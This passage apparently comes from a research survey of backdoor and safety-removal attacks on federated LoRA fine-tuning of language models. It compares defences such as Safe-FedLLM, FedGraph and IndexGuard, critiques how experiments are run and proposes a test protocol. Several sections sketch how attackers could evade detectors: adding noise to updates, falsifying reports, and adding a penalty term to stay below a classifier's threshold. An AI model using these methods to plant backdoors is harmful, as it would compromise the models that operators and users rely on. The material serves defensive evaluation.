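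Attackers that share a trigger can still make their updates look different by adding random noise. Suppose four malicious clients have computed the same update, and each adds its own random vector slightly more than half as long as that update. Random vectors with millions of entries are almost perpendicular, so the cosine similarity between two of the noisy updates is just under 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, and FedGraph would not connect them. In a round where the honest clients are also unconnected, all ten clients would have the same description. Averaging the four malicious updates would halve the length of the noise relative to the shared part, so much of the attack would survive. This calculation has not been tested in an experiment, and the trick would fail in rounds where the honest clients do resemble one another.

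The second assumption is that clients report honestly. In Shadow-Level, the best variant of Safe-FedLLM, a client could train the inspected adapter on harmless data and the real one on harmful data, because nothing in the method links the two. In Step-Level, a client could invent the intermediate states. Only Client-Level scores the update that the server averages. Shadow-Level's results therefore apply mainly to attackers who can change a client's data but not its software.

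IndexGuard has the same weakness, which Dogani and colleagues tested. Their attacker trained on poisoned data but reported a mixture of positions from honest and poisoned training. Where the two sets of positions differed, a parameter b set how many came from the poisoned training. An AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.5 means detection is no better than chance.

| b | ASR after ten rounds, no defence | Detection accuracy | AUC |
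|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.1% | 71.2% | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 58.3% | 75.8% | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 62.6% | 77.7% | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 66.5% | 96.7% | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 82.4% | 100.0% | 1.00 |

The ASR without a defence should not depend on b, because a false report does not alter the update. It is therefore unclear why the ASR varies with b in the table, which Dogani and colleagues read as a trade-off between stealth and strength. Unless the attacker also changed the update, it could send the strongest update with the least suspicious report. Even at b = 0.1, where detection was close to chance, the backdoor worked more than half the time.

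As a remedy, they propose that each client supply a zero-knowledge proof to convince the server that the positions are correct without revealing the values. Their prototype took about four seconds to produce a proof with 32 private inputs, whereas a rank-8 adapter on the query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B has about 4.2 million parameters. The proof would show that the positions match a model the client has committed to, but the published version does not tie that model to the masked update the client later sends. The proof also could not show that the client trained on clean data.

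Finally, the attackers in the main experiments do not try to evade the detector. Safe-FedLLM's code is public and its classifier examines only the first layer, so an attacker who controls the training software could copy that layer's changes from a harmless training run and put the harmful behaviour into the remaining layers. This would probably weaken the attack only slightly, since a language model has dozens of layers, but the paper does not test it. FedLNS explicitly excludes attackers who imitate honest signatures. AugMP (May 2026) is one example of attack research moving in this direction.

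### Inspecting the finished adapter

A server can also examine the adapter after training ends, using a classifier such as PEFTGuard. According to Dogani and colleagues, PEFTGuard is trained on PADBench, a labelled collection of clean and backdoored adapters, and classifies adapters by their attention-layer weights. In their comparison on ten combinations of dataset and trigger, its accuracy was between 98% and 100%, about the same as IndexGuard's.

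In a federation, the server could run such a classifier on the averaged adapter alone. Clients would not have to reveal their individual updates or report anything extra, so this check would be compatible with secure aggregation. It would also avoid the problem of lone attackers, because it looks for the backdoor in the final model and does not compare clients.

However, a final inspection cannot identify the client responsible. If it finds a backdoor after 100 rounds, the operator must repair the adapter or discard every participant's work. Checking the averaged adapter after each round would reduce the wasted work, but the backdoor might at first be too weak to detect. The averaged adapter also combines updates from many honest clients and may differ from the adapters in PADBench. Like Safe-FedLLM's classifier, PEFTGuard was trained on known attacks, so it may miss new triggers even if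 it detects familiar ones accurately.

Behavioural tests don't depend on the model's weights. An auditor could examine the model's output token by token and look for phrases that suddenly make one response almost certain. This might work for a backdoor that always produces the same link or insult. It would be harder for one that only stops the model from refusing, because the answers vary with the request. The auditor would also have to try an input close enough to the trigger.

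Clients receive the global adapter in every round, so an attacker could run any public inspection tool on it before the operator does. If the tool flagged the adapter, the attacker could weaken the backdoor or change its trigger before training ended.

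## How attacks and defences are tested, and what the tests miss

A detector can be almost perfect in one federation and nearly useless in another, so its error rates mean little without the experimental conditions. The table lists those conditions for seven studies of backdoors, safety attacks and prompt tuning.

| Study | Model | Trained part | Clients (sampled per round) | Malicious clients | Rounds | How the clients' data differ | Measure of success | Does the attacker adapt? |
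|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vuillod and colleagues | Vision transformer, 86 million parameters | LoRA, ranks 2, 8 and 32; full model | 100 (10) | 5 | 1,500 | Random mixtures of classes | Pictures with the trigger put into the attacker's class | Trigger only |
| Ye and colleagues | Llama2-7B | LoRA, rank 32 | 10 (3) | 3 | 100 | Malicious clients hold a different dataset | Safe answers to harmful requests | No |
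| *Safe-FedLLM* | Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA, rank 8 | 10 (3) | 2 to 5 | 100 | As in the previous row | As in the previous row | No |
| Li and colleagues (chat models) | Four models, 3 to 7 billion | LoRA, (IA)³ or normalisation factors | 15 (15) | 1 to 5 | 20 to 25 | Malicious clients hold a different dataset | Harmful answers, according to an OpenAI model | No |
| Chen and colleagues (FedGraph) | Three models, about 7 billion | LoRA, rank 32 | 10 (10) | 1 to 4 | 20 or 10 | Random mixtures of text lengths | Attacker's response to a prompt with the trigger | Not in the main tests |
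| Zhao and colleagues (scattered poison) | Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B | LoRA, rank 4 | 10 (10) | None; honest clients hold poisoned data | 100 | Similar data everywhere | Attacker's response to a question with the trigger | No |
| Zhai and colleagues | CLIP | Prompt vectors | 20 (20) | 1 | 20 | Five classes per client, none shared | Pictures with the trigger put into the attacker's class | Trigger only |

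"Trigger only" means the attacker adjusts the trigger to the current global model but does not tailor the attack to a defence. None of the seven studies reports repeated runs of its main experiments.

Comparisons within a row are the safest. Ye and colleagues and *Safe-FedLLM* have the most similar setups, with the same datasets, number of rounds and sampling, but even their helpfulness scores are not comparable. With the same honest conversations and no attack, Llama2-7B scored 4.19 out of 10 in Ye and colleagues' tests, while the newer Llama3.1-8B scored only 2.72 in *Safe-FedLLM*. *Safe-FedLLM* used GPT-5-mini as the grader, which did not exist when Ye and colleagues first published their results, so the gap may reflect a stricter grader.

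Final success rates can also mislead because they don't show how often the model gave unsafe answers without an attack. On the AdvBench requests, 88% of the answers in Ye and colleagues' federation were unsafe after the attack on WildChat with BeaverTails, but 57% were already unsafe without an attack. In Li and colleagues' medical federation, the share of harmful answers to these requests rose from 1% without an attack to 84% with one. The first attack therefore added 31 percentage points and the second 82.

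Chen and colleagues also used AdvBench, but trained on 420 of its 520 requests and tested on the other 100. Their honest clients were therefore trained to refuse requests from the same list as the test. Ye and colleagues' federations had no such training, so their results measure how far the behaviour carries over to new requests.

### Attack budgets

The number of malicious updates that reach the server is a rough measure of an attacker's budget. Ye and colleagues' attackers sent 90 out of 300 updates on average. Li and colleagues' sent 60 out of 300 when three clients were malicious, and Vuillod and colleagues' sent about 15 out of 300 in the 30-round window. The amount of training behind each update also differed. A malicious client processed 160 examples per round in Ye and colleagues' study, and 200 at a much higher learning rate in Li and colleagues'.

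Comparisons between attacks can depend on how many malicious clients each attack is given. The Distributed Backdoor Attack (DBA) splits its trigger among several clients. According to Vuillod and colleagues, its inventors tested it with four times as many attackers as the baseline, because each attacker poisoned only a quarter of the trigger's pixels. Later studies, including *A3FL*, gave all attacks the same number of malicious clients, and DBA then took longer to implant its backdoor.

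Vuillod and colleagues also used five malicious clients for every attack. In their version of DBA, each malicious client picks one of the trigger's four pieces at random whenever it takes part. About 15 malicious updates are expected in 30 rounds, so each piece appears in fewer than four on average, while the baseline trains its complete red square in all 15. In 200 rounds, each piece appears about 25 times. DBA's poor results in the short window may therefore be due more to the small number of malicious updates than to splitting the trigger.

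Comparing attacks with equal numbers of malicious clients suits an operator who worries about how many accounts an attacker can control, while matching the number of poisoned pixels isolates the effect of splitting the trigger. A study could report both comparisons, since neither is obviously fairer. It should also state what the attacker has to control, because Neurotoxin requires changes to the training code, whereas the plain red square requires only poisoned data.

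### Disagreement between safety judges

Ye and colleagues measured safety with MD-Judge, the refusal-phrase search, and a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The table gives their results for WildChat and BeaverTails.

| Model | Phrase search | MD-Judge | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.04 | 43.27 | −1.63 |
| Attack, plain average | 38.65 | 12.31 | −2.73 |
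| Attack, DnC | 41.15 | 7.12 | −2.63 |
| Attack, repaired with an existing dataset | 57.31 | 17.50 | −2.26 |
| Attack, repaired with another model's data | 82.12 | 82.12 | −1.08 |

Without an attack, 411 of the 520 answers passed the phrase search, but only 225 passed MD-Judge. So at least 186 answers contained a refusal phrase but were still classified as unsafe by MD-Judge. An answer that apologises and then gives the instructions would be an example.

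The choice of judge can change how well a defence appears to work. DnC slightly improved safety according to the phrase search and the reward model, but MD-Judge scored it five points below plain averaging. Repair with an existing dataset recovered 46% of the lost safety as measured by the phrase search, but 17% as measured by MD-Judge. The disagreement was reversed in *Safe-FedLLM*'s tests on Llama3.1-8B with LMSYS-Chat and MaliciousGen, where FLAME lowered the phrase score from 52.88 to 48.85 but raised MD-Judge's from 12.31 to 14.81.

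Large effects, such as those of the attack itself and of the repair with another model's data, remain when a different judge is used, but differences of a few points between aggregation rules often do not. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their judge, an OpenAI model, gives only an approximate assessment.

### When the dataset gives the attacker away

In all three studies of safety attacks in the table, the malicious clients hold a different dataset from the honest ones. A filter that separates the two groups may be detecting the difference in datasets rather than the harm. Li and colleagues' experiments with robust aggregation show how much this can matter. Three of their 15 clients trained Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct on harmful answers from BeaverTails. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that the final model answered harmfully.

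| Data of the 12 honest clients | Plain average | Median | DnC | ClippedClustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 83.5% | 84.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Mathematics problems | 49.5% | 40.5% | 85.5% | 3.0% |
| Six clients with each | 77.5% | 80.0% | 82.5% | 81.0% |

ClippedClustering, which limits the length of updates and groups similar ones, stopped the attack almost completely when all the honest clients had the same kind of data, but failed when they had two kinds. Anyone who tested only medical questions would have recommended both DnC and ClippedClustering.

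The explanation in the paper's abstract, "highly heterogeneous data distributions", accounts for only the last row. DnC also failed when every honest client's data consisted of mathematics problems, making the model much less safe than plain averaging did. That would happen if DnC removed honest clients and kept malicious ones.

An experiment can separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of using different datasets by giving honest clients the safe answers from BeaverTails and malicious clients the unsafe ones. *Safe-FedLLM* took a weaker precaution by training its classifier without the first 4,000 conversations of each honest dataset or the first 2,500 examples of each malicious one.

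Backdoor studies mostly avoid the problem, because a malicious client usually adds triggers to part of an ordinary dataset. In their jailbreak experiment, Chen and colleagues gave both honest and malicious clients requests from AdvBench, which removed the difference in topic. However, the honest clients' answers were short refusals and the malicious clients' answers began with compliance, so the two groups' data still differed in form.

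### Small federations, small tests and averages

With ten clients, the smallest possible malicious share is 10%. The lowest share in the language-model studies in the table is one client in 15, or 6.7%. When Ye and colleagues enlarged their federation to 50 and 100 clients, they kept the share at 30%, so the larger runs show that the attack works with more clients but not that it works with a smaller malicious share. One also cannot extrapolate from these results to a share of 1%, because the first few malicious clients often caused most of the damage.

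The number of test prompts also limits precision. Chen and colleagues tested each backdoor on 100 prompts. If an attack's true success rate is 50%, the measured rate will usually fall between 40% and 60%, depending on which prompts happen to be chosen. Zero successes in 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

Testing on more prompts would not show how much the results vary between training runs. In *Safe-FedLLM*'s two attack-free runs of Llama3.1-8B on WildChat, the phrase search gave scores of 84.81 and 82.31.

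Detection rates also look more precise than they are. Most rates in the FedGraph paper are multiples of 1.25%, as they would be if the detector had judged 80 malicious submissions, four in each of 20 rounds. The same four clients made these submissions in every round, using the same data, so a detector that caught a client once would probably catch it again. Testing the detector on 80 different attackers would be a much stronger test.

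Average accuracy can hide harm to one group of users. When Li and colleagues applied DnC to the federation with both medical and mathematics clients, the model scored 52.0% on medical questions and 83.2% on mathematics. The average, 67.6%, is less than one point below the average before fine-tuning. But medical accuracy fell almost five points, from 56.9%, even though six clients supplied medical data. This is probably because DnC discarded some of those clients.

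A targeted attack can be even harder to notice. If ten out of 1,000 medical questions concern a particular drug and the model gets all ten wrong, its accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, which could easily be mistaken for random variation.

### Simulated clients and real ones

Most simulations divide one dataset with a Dirichlet distribution, which draws a random mixture of categories for each client. A parameter α controls how uneven the mixtures are. With K categories, the average probability that two examples from the same client belong to the same category is

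(α + 1) / (Kα + 1).

Two studies that use the same value of α are not necessarily comparable. Vuillod and colleagues used α = 0.9, as did Chen and colleagues. For Vuillod and colleagues' ten types of land use, the formula gives 0.19, compared with 0.10 for an even mixture. For Chen and colleagues' five ranges of text length, it gives 0.35, compared with 0.20. The two federations are about equally uneven by this measure, but a client in the first may have no pictures of rivers, while a client in the second may only have more long prompts.

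Real clients differ in several ways at once. Hospitals in different countries may write in different languages, treat different diseases and keep notes of different lengths. A simulation that divides a dataset among clients by text length alone spreads language and subject evenly, so its honest clients are more alike than real ones. A defence that removes unusual updates would therefore wrongly exclude fewer honest clients in the simulation than in a real federation.

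Jiang and colleagues distinguish between data, task and resource heterogeneity in federated language models. The studies in the table mostly vary only the data. The main exception is Li and colleagues' mixture of medical and mathematics clients. Within each experiment, all clients train at the same rank and do the same kind of local training, so the studies don't show how a defence treats an honest client that has to stop early because its hardware is weak.

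Some benchmarks are more realistic. FedLLM-Bench, published in 2024, groups its data by the people who produced it, so each client's examples reflect one person's language, interests and habits. Chen and colleagues cite this benchmark but use their own split by text length. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat also contain conversations with real users, but *Safe-FedLLM* appears to have divided one block of conversations into equal shares of 500, which would mix many users within each client.

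None of the seven studies ran the same attack on a simulated split and a natural one, so the error that simulation introduces is unknown. Researchers could measure it by training twice on the same conversations, once grouped by user and once shuffled. Even a natural split would not reproduce dropouts, software faults or a client whose data change during training.

### What an adaptive test requires

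An adaptive attacker looks for the most harmful update that the defence will accept. If H measures the harm done by the new global model, p is the attacker's weight in the average, and the server rejects updates whose suspicion score s exceeds τ, the attacker's problem is

Δ* = argmax H(w + pΔ), subject to s(Δ) ≤ τ.

Such a test has to give the attacker the defence's scoring method and a good estimate of its threshold. The attack must also work when the defence is switched off, since otherwise its failure is not evidence that the defence works. The attacker should also be able to vary the attack's strength, because a weaker attack that evades detection can do more damage than a strong one that the server removes.

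The Client-Level version of *Safe-FedLLM* shows what such a test could find. Its classifier scores each update from 0 to 1 and converts the score into a weight. By the published formula, a client with a score of 0 keeps 99% of its usual weight, a client at the detection threshold of 0.8 keeps 51%, and a client with a score of 1 keeps 13%. Suppose the server samples one malicious client and two honest ones with scores of 0. Without the defence, the attacker supplies a third of the average. With it, the attacker's share falls to 6% if its score is 1, but only to 20% if its score is 0.8.

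The score is a logistic function of aᵀx + c, where x describes the changes in the first layer, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to aᵀx + c = ln 4, or about 1.39. An attacker could add the penalty

λ · max(0, aᵀx + c − 1.39)

to the training error and increase λ until the score stayed below the threshold. The attacker would need a and c, but could train a similar classifier on the same public datasets if the model and the starting adapter were known. Nobody has reported this experiment, so it is unclear how much harm would remain.

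Few defences for federated fine-tuning come with an adaptive test. *IndexGuard* and *ProtegoFed* report partial ones, and *FedMAST* reports a more direct one on image classifiers. *Safe-FedLLM* and the two studies that repair a model with safety training report none.

A defence that withstands adaptive attacks in one setting may fail in another. Chen and colleagues describe FLAME as resistant to adaptive attacks, but in their own LoRA federation it failed against attackers who did not try to evade it.

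### A test protocol for a new defence

The table sets out a possible protocol for testing a new detector for LoRA updates on a language model with eight billion parameters. Recommendations marked "inferred" in the last column come from comparing studies, not from a cited author.

| Decision | Worked example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | State whether the attacker controls data, code or the submitted numbers, and for how long | Vuillod and colleagues |
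| Client counts | Ten clients, all in every round, with one and then three malicious; 100 clients, ten sampled, with five malicious | Inferred; the last setting is that of Vuillod and colleagues |
| Client data | Group examples by real user or site; give honest and malicious clients the same source | Inferred |
| Attack window | 30 and 200 rounds | Vuillod and colleagues |
| LoRA rank | 4 and 32 on the same model | Varying the rank comes from Vuillod and colleagues; the values are inferred |
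| Attack types | Develop the detector on a word trigger; test it also on a style trigger and a safety attack | Inferred |
| Honest minority | Give one honest client data in another language and record how often the detector excludes it | Inferred |
| Adaptive attack | Give the attacker the code and thresholds; confirm that the attack works without the detector | Inferred; the IndexGuard and FedMAST papers contain partial examples |
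| After the attack | Continue honest training for 300 rounds and measure the ASR throughout | Measuring lifespan comes from Vuillod and colleagues; 300 rounds is inferred |
| Safety judges | Use two automatic judges and have people label a sample of the answers | Inferred |

The group needs both attack windows and both ranks because a low rank made a backdoor fade sooner after a short attack but last longer after a long one. With ten updates per round and at most three attackers, the ten-client federations also meet Krum's sample-size condition, so Krum can serve as a fair baseline there.

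Thresholds should be fixed before the final tests, because operators cannot tune them to attacks they have not seen. Chen and colleagues chose FedGraph's similarity threshold of 0.8 after trying five values on the same triggers they used for the main results. The choice made only a moderate difference on average, with detection ranging from 85% to 96%. But at a threshold of 0.7, the detector caught only 70% of the malicious updates for one trigger type and wrongly removed 17% of the honest ones.

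An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for the minority client. FedGraph wrongly removed 2.33% of honest updates in its main test. If all those errors had fallen on one of the six honest clients, that client would have lost 14% of its updates. The group should therefore report removals separately for each client, including in runs without an attack, and test the final model on questions in the minority client's language.

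Tests after an attack should use prompts with and without the trigger, and should include a second attack by the same attacker. Vuillod and colleagues suggest studying several separate attack windows, because a partly forgotten backdoor might be easier to plant again. They also propose studying an attacker who starts with one client, builds up to five and then loses them. Their experiments include neither scenario.

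The protocol takes 136 runs, which is a lot of compute but feasible. Three federations, two windows and two ranks give 12 conditions. Testing each condition against four attacks (word trigger, style trigger, safety attack and adaptive attack), with and without the detector, takes 96 runs. Repeating the worst condition for each attack four more times, again with and without the detector, adds 32, and runs without an attack add eight.

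In the *Safe-FedLLM* experiments, training an eight-billion-parameter model for 100 rounds with three clients per round took 2 hours 35 minutes under plain averaging, or about half a minute per client update. At that speed, the 136 runs would take roughly four weeks on eight graphics cards, not counting time to design the adaptive attack or judge the answers. A smaller research group could begin with the adaptive attack on ten clients at one rank. If the detector fails there, it needs a redesign before the remaining runs.
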